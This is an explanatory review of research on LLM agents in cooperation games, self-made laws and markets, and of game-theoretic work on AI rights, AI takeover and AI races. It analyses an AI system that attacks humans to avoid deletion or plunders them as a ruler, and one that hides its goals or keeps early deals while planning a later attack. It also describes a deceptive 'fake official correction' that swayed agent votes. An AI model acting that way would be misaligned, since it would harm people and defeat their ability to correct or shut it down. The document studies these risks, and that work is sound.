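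The mixed groups are a better test, because their agents could communicate whether or not they had a manager. Each group contained five of the six models, and with an elected manager, every group cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, the group that left out Qwen stayed at 99.5%, and the other five fell to between 80.5% and 90%. A group of one Qwen agent and four Claude agents cooperated without a manager. Each unmanaged group played only two games, so these figures are rough. In two separate experiments without communication or a manager, Gemini cooperated 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other.

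It is less clear how the managers used their powers. Seyedin and colleagues describe Grok as a silent manager that relies on punishment, and Claude as one that makes deals and warns of consequences. But in the experiment where one model managed four workers of another, their table lists no punishments or rewards by any manager. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the table may be incomplete. Full contributions alone would raise a group's earnings by 1,200 tokens over 20 rounds, but the table gives a gain of 1,520 for Grok workers managed by Claude. The difference suggests that someone gave out rewards.

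The manager did affect how much the workers gave in that experiment. Claude workers contributed 19.9 tokens under a Grok manager but only 10.0 under a Qwen manager. Qwen workers cooperated more than 90% of the time under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o, and gave between 13.4 and 19.0 tokens.

**Wages.** A salary of five tokens a round led three more models to offer private deals, and Qwen more than doubled its rate of offering them. Some of these offers were ordinary campaign promises to reward high contributors, so a deal isn't necessarily corrupt. Most failed. Of the deals the researchers could trace to the end, both sides honoured 18%, voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Ambitious Genoese clans had the same difficulty bribing a podestà.

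Two versions of the game reduced oversight of punishments. In one, only the target learned of a punishment. In the other, the target lost tokens without an official explanation, though it could guess who was responsible because only the manager could punish. Several models that had kept their promises when punishment was public broke a few in these versions. The differences are a few percentage points in a handful of games, and the researchers give no margins of error. Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises whether or not punishment was public.

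The agents voted for a manager every five rounds. Single-model groups never replaced theirs in 27 elections. Mixed groups did so in four of 48, with Claude and Grok taking the job from each other. Opposition votes were split among several candidates, so the incumbent could win without a majority. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that elections do not correct bad management, but these elections hardly tested that. The single-model groups may have had no better candidate to choose, since all the candidates were copies of the same model, and the mixed groups were already cooperating almost all the time. A fairer test would install a manager that punishes cooperators or keeps rewards for its friends, and see whether the others vote it out.

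### Guaranteeing a trade instead of punishing a cheat

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared an adapted version of the rule graph with six other mechanisms. In their market, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each produce one of three goods and gain only from consuming the other two, so they have to barter. An agent can accept an offer and then keep both sides' goods. After round 50, the researchers began adding programs that always cheat, and there were 16 of them by the end. These are the average earnings of honest agents:

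| Mechanism | First 50 rounds, no added cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediation:** the software completes a trade if both sides hand it over | 359 | 1,556 |
| **Rewiring:** agents drop partners and seek new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| **Rule graph:** a program warns, fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | 318 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts:** a breach costs 6 | 271 | 1,130 |
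| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 1,105 |
| **Court:** a complaint costs 1, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 206 | 852 |
| **Peer punishment:** spending 1 removes 3 from the target | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. The rule graph made no difference to earnings until the cheats arrived. In the last 50 rounds, earnings were 319 with the rule graph and 283 with communication alone. The rule graph also produced the most equal earnings.

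They attribute the poor result for peer punishment to second-order free riding, but that can't be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished, the market would have been the same as the one with communication only. Yet honest agents earned 40% less than in that market, even before any cheats were added. Punishments may have destroyed earnings, as they did in many short laboratory games, or the extra options may have distracted the agents from trading.

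Contracts did badly because agents rejected many of them or let them expire, and broke 21% of those that came due. The market completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when agents could only communicate. Unlike the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, these contracts took several steps to conclude, and an agent could still breach one and pay the penalty.

Once both sides hand a trade over to a mediator, neither can cheat, and no punishment or paperwork is needed. Agents used mediation for 58% of trades, under rules they had voted on at the start. Honest agents' earnings even rose as cheats joined. When Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language-model saboteurs, the most effective attack reduced earnings by 13%.

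Mediators and formal contracts can only guarantee what the parties have agreed to, so they don't protect people outside the agreement. The firms in Lin's market earn the highest joint profit when they divide the market among themselves, so if they could sign the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues describe, they would form the cartel in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Customers would be protected only if they were also parties to the contract and could refuse to sign.

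## AI agents that may create their own enforcer

A designer can also leave the choice of an enforcer to the agents, as Hobbes left it to the sovereign's future subjects. Researchers have let language-model agents decide whether to submit to a ruler, join a group that can punish, or pass laws that bind them all. The agents often accept common rules, but they seldom punish one another, and a short note in the prompt can change how they vote.

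### Nine agents and a sovereign

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put nine agents in a simulated state of nature. Each agent starts with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and each day it can farm, trade or rob another agent. An agent's chance of winning a fight depends on a strength score. Each agent also has random scores for aggressiveness and greed, and remembers the last 30 actions that involved it. Agents can concede to one another, which creates a hierarchy and lowers the risk of conflict.

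According to Dai and colleagues, the agents began by robbing each other and ended up in a peaceful commonwealth under an absolute sovereign, a single agent to whom the others had surrendered some of their freedom in return for security. A hierarchy like this could bring peace even if its ruler never punished anyone, since agents who have already conceded have less to fight about.

Training data may explain much of the result. The text that language models learn from almost certainly includes *Leviathan* and many summaries of it, so a model choosing the next action of a hungry farmer among robbers may simply follow Hobbes's account. The researchers also supplied several of Hobbes's premises. Their prompt describes a need for survival, a desire for peace and stability, and a hope for social status. They kept the agents' strength scores close together so that none could dominate early on, and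 Hobbes too assumed that people are roughly equal in strength. The outcome also varied with settings such as the agents' memory length, the population size and the wording of the prompts.

A more informative test would use a world where Hobbes's story and self-interest lead to different outcomes, for instance because every agent can protect its own food with little effort. If a sovereign emerged there too, the agents would probably be imitating Hobbes.

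### Choosing a group that can punish

Public goods games make it easier to tell what self-interest requires. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models the choice that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given to people. Seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds, each with three steps:

1. Every agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
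2. It gets 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members.
3. Members of the group with sanctions can spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token either adds one token to another member's earnings or removes three.

The extra tokens would be a reason to join this group if only its members received them, but the reported earnings are possible only if everyone did. Agents can't communicate, and their labels change every round, so they can't build reputations. When all seven join the group with sanctions, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six used one punishment token on it.

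| Model | Mean contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high setting | 63% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
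| o3-mini, medium setting | 55% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 46% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 46% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 27–63% of their tokens, while traditional models contributed 69–94%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the difference to self-interested calculation. References to the Nash equilibrium were much more common in responses from agents whose contributions declined over time than in those from cooperative agents, and o1-mini's responses included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

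That account fits o1-mini, but it was the only model whose cooperation steadily collapsed. At its low and medium settings, o3-mini kept contributing about half its tokens whatever happened, which isn't what a selfish player would do. It also contributed more at higher reasoning settings, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests (though the high setting, like o1-preview, had only one run). The reasoning models tested cooperated less than the traditional ones, but we don't know whether reasoning was the cause.

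Few of these agents were willing to punish others, although most were willing to risk being punished themselves. All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas the people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and earned the most. At its high setting, o3-mini had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards and earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 that each agent would get if nobody contributed or used sanctions.

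Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, is more pessimistic and calls the option to punish "inert". Teo's agents, which were Qwen 2.5 open models of six sizes, also punished contributors. The game followed the antisocial-punishment experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, with groups of four, ten rounds and a return of 0.4 on each contributed token.

Teo's results without punishment suggest why punishment did so little. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in this game, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount. Agents that barely respond to the game's incentives are unlikely to respond to fines either. But this is a single-author working draft about one family of older, fairly small models. Teo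 cites a benchmark in which more capable models did defect in the last round, so those models may also be easier to deter.

### Five agents who write laws for a lake

The agents in these public goods games could only use the sanctions that the experimenters had designed. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents write their own laws. Five copies of a model fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 tons of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can safely take half the capacity every round.

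The lake can create the same dilemma as a public goods game. When fish are scarce, a ton left in the water becomes two, but if all five agents share those two tons equally, the agent that left the fish gets back only 0.4 tons. An agent that wants more fish therefore does better to catch that ton itself.

After fishing, the agents make laws:

1. They discuss the state of the lake.
2. Each may propose a law, written as a short program in the language Python.
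3. The software tests the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks the game's rules, its author has up to two chances to repair it.
4. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects.
5. If a majority approves, the software runs the law every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

A law can limit catches, set how much of an excess catch an agent forfeits, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member. It can't create resources or set a catch limit so low that an agent must starve. The agents only decide what the enforcer should do. Software carries out the laws, so no agent has to spend resources on enforcement or be trusted with it.

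Rehm ran the game with eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Qwen and Mistral, and compared agents that could pass laws with agents that could only talk. A run succeeds if it reaches round 12 and nobody has starved. Each percentage covers 40 runs:

| Condition | Sustainable catch (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
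| Tight supply | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance could be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons (p = 0.211). Four of the nine additional successes came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which emptied the lake within about three rounds when it had no laws. Across the three conditions, agents passed 531 of 2,171 proposed laws. Nearly half the proposals were catch limits, and about a third of those passed, so the agents were sometimes willing to restrict themselves.

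### Voting on who has to leave

Under fatal scarcity, the lake's capacity falls to 56 tons. Five agents take 35 tons from a full lake, leaving 21, which doubles to 42. Their next catch leaves 7, which doubles to 14, enough for only two of them. Four agents would take 28 tons, and the lake would refill to 56 each round. The group therefore needs either savings or fewer members.

Under fatal scarcity, the agents proposed 118 laws that would immediately remove specific agents, and passed two. Agents that would have been removed voted for these laws 6% of the time, and agents that would have stayed voted for them 18% of the time. Rehm concludes that the agents could write laws that would save the community but couldn't pass them.

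The other experiments show that voting was only part of the problem. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, every removal law took effect, but only 15% of runs succeeded. That agent also enacted fewer laws of all kinds. In another version, the treasury began with 100 units. The lake yields 28 units a round, 7 fewer than five agents need, so the treasury could have covered the shortfall for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Nobody had to leave, yet 29 of the 40 runs failed, and agents overfished in more than half the rounds. All five could also have survived under tight supply by saving early surpluses, but agents with laws succeeded in only 5% of runs.

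Of the 118 removal laws, 91 would have removed two or more agents at once. Rehm doesn't count removal as starvation, so a run can succeed with only one agent left. The only success with ordinary voting under fatal scarcity came from a law that removed four of the five agents, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents it removed. Its description promised a fair lottery, but the code favoured agents with the fewest rounds in the game. Since all five had played the same number of rounds, their order in a list decided who stayed. Voters saw a summary and the names, but not the code.

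These votes therefore provide little evidence about whether agents would appoint an enforcer to punish defectors. The removal laws that Rehm prints in full select agents by position in a list, time in the game or poverty, and none targets overfishing. Removing an agent that has kept to its catch limit under such a law is closer to a wrongful fine than to punishment for defecting.

Extended reasoning helped here. When Rehm turned it on under fatal scarcity, agents passed 30% of removal laws instead of 3%, and 27.5% of runs succeeded, all by removing members. Reasoning might help on the lake but not in the public goods game partly because a law binds everyone, so even a selfish agent can gain by voting for it, whereas a voluntary contribution leaves the others free to defect. But self-interest can't explain everything. When agents cast separate test votes on their own removal, reasoning changed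 155 votes from no to yes and only 44 from yes to no.

### A law for a crisis that may not come

Rehm also took a removal law from one of the runs and had agents vote on different versions of it. In some, the removal happened at once. In others, it would happen only if the fish stock later fell to 10 tons. The ballot either named the agent that would go or did not. These are the approval rates:

| | Removal now | Removal in a later crisis |
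|---|---|---|
| Ballot names the agent | 9.3% | 33.0% |
| Ballot does not name the agent | 15.0% | 55.0% |

Most voters understood what they were approving. In an earlier round of the same experiment, two-thirds of those voting on the delayed removal that named no agent mentioned the removal in their reasons. Naming the agent at risk mattered mainly when that agent was the voter. For the delayed removal, naming the voter lowered approval from 54% to 15%, while naming another agent lowered it only from 56% to 51%.

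Both effects fit Hume's view that people overvalue what is near and favour themselves, and so can agree to a general rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. Agents also have a simpler reason to prefer the delayed law, since it may never remove anyone. In the full game, agents passed 66 removal laws whose previews removed nobody, and only 24 of those laws were in runs that later removed a member. Rehm's comparison can't show whether agents preferred delay itself or sensibly gave less weight to a penalty that might not happen.

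### Penalties with nobody to collect them

On Rehm's lake, software carried out every law that passed. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) studied agents whose rules existed only as text in their prompts. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, played a public goods game, a resource-gathering game on a grid, and a trading game. Every ten rounds, a program eliminated the worst-performing agent.

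Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten rounds each agent could propose two amendments, which passed by majority vote. A third set received a constitution that an outside optimiser had found beforehand. The optimiser had a language model revise the rules 30 times, tested the versions in simulated games and built on those that scored well. The score rises with productivity and survival and falls with conflict, and its practical maximum is about 0.6.

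In the public goods game, the optimiser's constitution had three rules. Agents had to contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less, and announce that they would contribute fully. Niranjani and colleagues kept these rules unchanged while they varied the multiplier:

| Multiplier | No constitution | Agents' own rules | Optimiser's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
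| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The optimiser designed its rules for a multiplier of 1.5, and they did best at that value. At 0.75, every 10 tokens in the pot become 7.5, so contributing destroys wealth, but the rules still required it. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier and adapt. The optimiser's rules also did best in the gathering game, while neither kind of constitution made a significant difference to trading.

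None of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules proposed that agents should pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues infer that self-governing agents are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. But in their table, 29 of the 30 final constitutions included penalties, such as a cut in the share of resources for an agent that contributed too little. The agents wanted penalties but expected the program that eliminated agents, or some automatic process, to impose them. Nothing in the simulation did, so their rules were what Hobbes called covenants without the sword.

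It is also doubtful that punishment explains the optimiser's success. Niranjani and colleagues measure conflict in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, which was zero in every run. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Running the game again without the punishment rule would help to distinguish these explanations. The optimiser also had a hint about punishment, because its evaluator was told to assess whether a constitution used it strategically. The instructions for proposing amendments did not mention punishment, but those for the game did.

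### Voters with nothing at stake

Fish and tokens matter to these agents only as far as their training and prompts make them matter. Unlike people in a laboratory, who take their earnings home, a language-model agent keeps nothing after a run. A prompt can therefore change its alignment weight. In Rehm's experiments, when the lake could feed only four of five agents, 34% voted for a law that removed them personally. A note that praised sacrifice and promised the community's survival as its reward raised this to 91%. A note that told agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%.

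The agents also gave more weight to whether a removal was legitimate than to how much it would harm the removed agent. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, half of them approved removing another agent. This fell to 40% when a note said that the removed agent would not survive long, and to 23% when a note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and a warning. The law met none of these conditions.

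All these groups had between four and nine members. On a lake with five agents, each vote is likely to matter and everyone can follow what the others do, as with Hume's two neighbours but not his thousand. The models also go out of date quickly, and newer ones have superseded all those that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran in early 2025.

In most of these groups, every member was also a copy of the same model. A majority of five copies provides less protection than a majority of five people who think independently, because an argument that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, to vote to remove an agent from a lake that could feed everyone. The most effective message was a fake official correction claiming that the lake could not feed everyone, that the agent had agreed to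 leave, and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval of the removal rose from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40. Software that faithfully carries out every law would also carry out one that passed because the voters were deceived.

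## One law for humans and advanced AI systems

The researchers in those experiments could switch off their agents at any time. People might not be able to switch off an AI system that can copy itself to other computers, earn money and attack anyone who tries to stop it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask which laws would give such a system and the people around it a reason to leave each other alone. They propose letting the system make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations do.

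The AI system considered here pursues goals its makers didn't intend, anticipates what people will do, and is roughly as capable as they are. Humans can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would win any fight. When capabilities are similar, each side has to think about what the other will do.

### Why each side would attack

An attack by humans means deleting the system, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An attack by the system means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Salib and Goldstein's payoffs are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs multiplied by 1,000, with the system's payoff first:

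| | Humans leave it alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system leaves humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AI system attacks** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

An AI company and its AI system each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. The company owns the system and everything the system earns, so the company loses any computing power the system spends on its own goals. It would rather delete the system and run a more obedient successor, and police and courts would back the company if the system resisted. The system therefore has reason to disable everyone who might help the company. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, because the other could recover and strike back.

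A company that deletes its AI system gets the whole benefit, but everyone shares the risk of retaliation. Humans as a group might therefore want peace while each owner still wants to attack.

Salib and Goldstein chose these payoffs for illustration and acknowledge that the real game might be a stag hunt. It would be a stag hunt if the two sides already depended on each other's work so much that a successful attack was worth less than 3,000. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case.

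Threatening the system with punishment would not change its choice. It already expects humans to delete it, so a fine or a prison sentence would not make it any worse off.

### A right not to be deleted

The law could forbid people to delete an AI system but still let them make it work for them almost all the time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an obedient system then gets 1,500, which leaves 3,500 for the humans who exploit it. This is an equilibrium, because the system would get only 1,000 by fighting and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. It is a strange one, because humans would be less safe if they left the system alone. The system would then get 3,000 by keeping the peace and 5,000 by attacking.

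This arrangement is also fragile. Humans have to give up at least 1,000 to prevent a revolt and still keep at least 3,000, which is possible only if a successful attack is worth at least 4,000. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they lose something every day it is in force, and a system that expected this would attack first.

### What courts do and what repetition does

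Trade leaves both sides better off, so Salib and Goldstein build their proposal on contracts. For example, an AI system could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Without a court, a single trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court then makes the cheater compensate the other party, each ends up with 2 after legal costs. This makes honest trade the best choice whatever the other party does.

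No court could enforce a contract not to attack, because after a successful attack there might be no court left, or nobody left to sue. The prospect of repeated trade has to prevent war instead. An attack yields a payoff of 5,000 once and ends the game, while trade yields 3 every round, so trade yields more in total after 1,667 rounds.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more rounds are needed. That is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and it beats a successful attack only if

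3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5,000, or δ ≥ 0.9994.

Below that, no number of rounds is enough. The requirement is harder to meet when the parties trade less often. If a round lasts a day, they can meet it even if trade has about a 20% chance of ending each year. If a round lasts a year, they must expect to trade for 1,667 years.

Two partners this patient wouldn't need a court to trade honestly, since grim trigger already works at a δ of 1/2. But most of the billions of humans would deal with a given system only occasionally, and a court lets them trade with it without knowing its record. A court can also stop one greedy owner from seizing a system's earnings and starting a war that everyone else would have to fight. Courts can hold individual humans to the bargain, but only the value of future trade keeps either side as a whole from attacking the other.

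Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein point out that their solution is a stag hunt. The trust it requires falls quickly as trade becomes more valuable:

| Expected rounds of trade | Value of trade | Confidence needed that the other side won't attack |
|---|---|---|
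| 1,000 | 3,000 | None is enough |
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

They expect trade to be worth far more than an attack, which would put the parties near the bottom of this table. They also think granting the rights would itself build trust by showing an AI system that humans know what they would lose in a war.

A bigger problem is that the model fixes the prize for attacking at 5,000, however rich trade makes the two sides. Suppose δ is 0.9996, so that future trade is worth 7,500, and each side saves its earnings of 3 a round, which the other could seize. After 834 rounds, the prize exceeds the value of further trade. Each side then wants to strike just before the other does, and cooperation unravels as in a game with a known last round. To prevent this, trade has to grow roughly as fast as the wealth it produces.

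People discussing the proposal online have raised the same worry about humans, who could pass a law to confiscate a rich AI system's property. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies can't vote, but governments rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of trade. But one of their footnotes describes the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted merchants for their wealth and made foreigners reluctant to do business with them. The prospect of losing trade did not stop the Inquisition, just as it had not stopped the rulers of Champagne.

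### A defendant that can ignore the court

An enforcer can deter only those it can punish. An AI system that can escape the courts but not overthrow them is like a merchant who has left the Champagne fairs owing money. The AI system will pay any judgment that costs less than losing all future trade, provided that others refuse to trade with a system that doesn't pay.

A system strong enough to capture the courts has a better alternative. Let w be its chance of winning a war, W the value of victory after all the damage, and v what it earns per round by obeying the law. If losing leaves it with nothing, it complies only if

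v/(1 − δ) ≥ wW.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the court's fine. The system obeys because it expects to gain more under the law than by force, and it will stop obeying if that changes. With v = 3 and W = 5,000, δ must be at least 0.9988 if the system has an even chance of winning, and at least 0.9994 if it is certain to win.

The same condition limits how the two sides can divide what they have. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40%. If the AI system's chance of winning rose to 90%, it would expect 72% from fighting and would accept no less in peace. As long as war destroys something, both sides will prefer some peaceful division to fighting, but property rights have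 to adjust to large shifts in power, or the stronger side would have a reason to fight.

Salib and Goldstein accept that no rights would restrain an all-powerful AI system, but they think a system would have to be extraordinarily strong before it could disregard the losses a war would bring. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked too fast for humans to destroy those things first. They suggest that humans could set up an automatic mechanism to destroy resources after a successful takeover.

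They would also attach duties to the rights. A system that owns property has something to lose, so a court could fine it for fraud or violence, or stop recognising its contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They would not give it a right to privacy, to improve itself or to copy itself freely. These limits could keep w low, but only if people can enforce them while the system is still weak enough to punish.

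Some evidence supports the idea that trade reduces conflict. Salib and Goldstein cite a study in which Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims had less religious conflict. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a review in which studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. But all of this evidence concerns human groups, which could not replace their trading partners with copies of themselves.

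### Will humans still have something to sell?

Trade can keep the peace in the long run only if AI systems still have a use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI systems become better than people at every task. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. The accountant has a comparative advantage because he gives up less than she would by doing the job.

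An AI system could likewise hire people to maintain its computers while it did more valuable work. Whether the system would benefit depends on which resource it is short of. People are useful to a system short of computer chips, because they can work without using any. But people do compete with the system for energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to take it and let people starve.

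The lawyer prefers hiring the accountant to doing the work herself, but she can't seize his house. A system that could take everything would compare what people produce for it with what it could do with the land, energy and materials that support them. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that what people produce would be worth more.

### When the AI system is the ruler

The economist Mancur Olson argued that even an unchecked ruler may have reason to leave people with something. A bandit passing through takes everything because he will never see his victims again. A bandit who settles down and controls the area loses future income if people stop producing, so he does better to tax them. Olson called this stake in the subjects' output an encompassing interest.

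Suppose people produce 1 − t when the tax rate is t. The ruler's revenue is t(1 − t), which peaks at 1/4 when t is 1/2. At that rate, people produce 1/2, compared with 1 without a tax, and keep 1/4. A self-interested ruler won't raise the tax above this rate, but it is still harsh.

Alignment makes a large difference here. If the ruler values people's income at α times its own, its best tax rate is

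t = (1 − 2α)/(2 − 2α)

for α up to 1/2. At α = 1/4, the rate falls to 1/3 and people keep 4/9 instead of 1/4. At α = 1/2, the ruler collects no tax at all. Partial alignment can therefore protect people even when nobody can punish the ruler.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's idea to a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that gives no weight to human welfare. The paper considers cases in which people have progressively less power. In the first, they can punish a system that steals from them, and they will if they would lose less by punishing it than they lose to the theft. In the second, they can't punish it but can move their work to a rival system's territory, so a patient system takes less in order to keep them. In the third, they can't leave either, and only the system's encompassing interest protects them.

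To see how much patience this requires, suppose people expect a tax of one half and therefore produce 0.5. The ruler can collect 0.25 every round, or seize all 0.5 now and earn a smaller amount, s, in every later round. Thompson's condition for taxing is then

δ ≥ (0.5 − 0.25)/(0.5 − s).

| What the ruler earns per round after plundering (s) | Discount factor needed for it to tax |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
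| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 or more | None is high enough |

Thompson assumes that the ruler earns less after plundering people than by taxing them, and argues that a system with no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough to tax. But if machines could use the same resources to produce more than the tax brings in, the system would gain more from plunder at any discount factor. Patience would then no longer protect people, because a more patient system would be more willing to accept initial losses to replace them. A system with no natural lifespan might also be impatient if it expected humans or a rival to shut it down.

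In the worst case, the system has only one chance to take anything. For this case, Thompson borrows a strategy from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing, and offer to make more if the system pays in advance. If leaving them alone is worth 6 to the system and the goods are worth 10 on delivery, the system will pay as long as it values later goods at 60% or more of immediate ones. But the strategy works only if nobody can force people to work. Thompson acknowledges elsewhere that a ruler might enslave people, and argues that it would still feed, educate and care for them as far as that increased their output.

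Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that humans can't impose credible punishments, that they can't leave, and that the system is impatient. The table suggests that this list is incomplete, because a patient system could also plunder people whose work it no longer needed. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient system that doesn't want what people have but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that people might bribe it to stop. To do so, they would need to offer something it couldn't easily make or take for itself.

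### Should people bargain with a system they can't control?

Some people who worry about dangerous AI support the idea. Barnett (2024) shared an early version of Salib and Goldstein's article in a forum post of the same name, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and said it matched many of his own thoughts about AI governance. Supporters in later online discussions argue that trying to control a system completely may give it the strongest reason to resist. They say a system will hide its goals if it expects people to delete it for having the wrong ones, but has less to hide if it can pursue them legally, and that people can then learn its goals from the deals it offers.

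Others object that this rewards the power to do harm. A thief doesn't get legal title to stolen goods by being good at stealing. Supporters can answer that the state refuses to bargain with thieves because it is much stronger than they are, but may have to negotiate with an opponent it can't defeat. Offering contract rights also differs from paying a ransom, since the AI system has to provide something useful in return.

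The more practical objection is that money and property could turn a system that people can still control into one they can't. Salib and Goldstein reply that where rights make any difference, they are more likely to reduce the risk of conflict than to increase it. That is plausible if a dangerous system already exists and would otherwise fight for its survival, but less convincing if people could still switch the system off safely, because rights would then let it gather resources before anyone had tested whether it would keep its agreements.

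People could start with small contracts and let a system hold more property as it built a record of keeping them. But a system that planned to attack later would also keep its early agreements, as long as the amount it could seize was growing faster than the risk of being caught. A good record would therefore be better evidence of trustworthiness if the system had passed up chances to cheat that it believed were real.

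## AI developers and states without a common enforcer

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which each company would stop only if the other did.

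AI companies can ask a government to enforce an agreement between them. The United States and China have no government above them, so they can rely on an agreement only if keeping it is already in both countries' interest or if they create an enforcer. Which of these they need depends on the game they are playing.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the development of powerful AI as a race in which a team can improve its chance of winning by being less safe. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals, so 1 − e works much like the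 alignment weight α.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning is worth se more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds x to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 1/2, and there is an even chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, although both would get 0.5 if they were completely safe. The race is a social dilemma because complete safety is not an equilibrium. If one team cut its safety level to 0.82 while the other stayed completely safe, its expected payoff would rise to 0.54.

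The model gives these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
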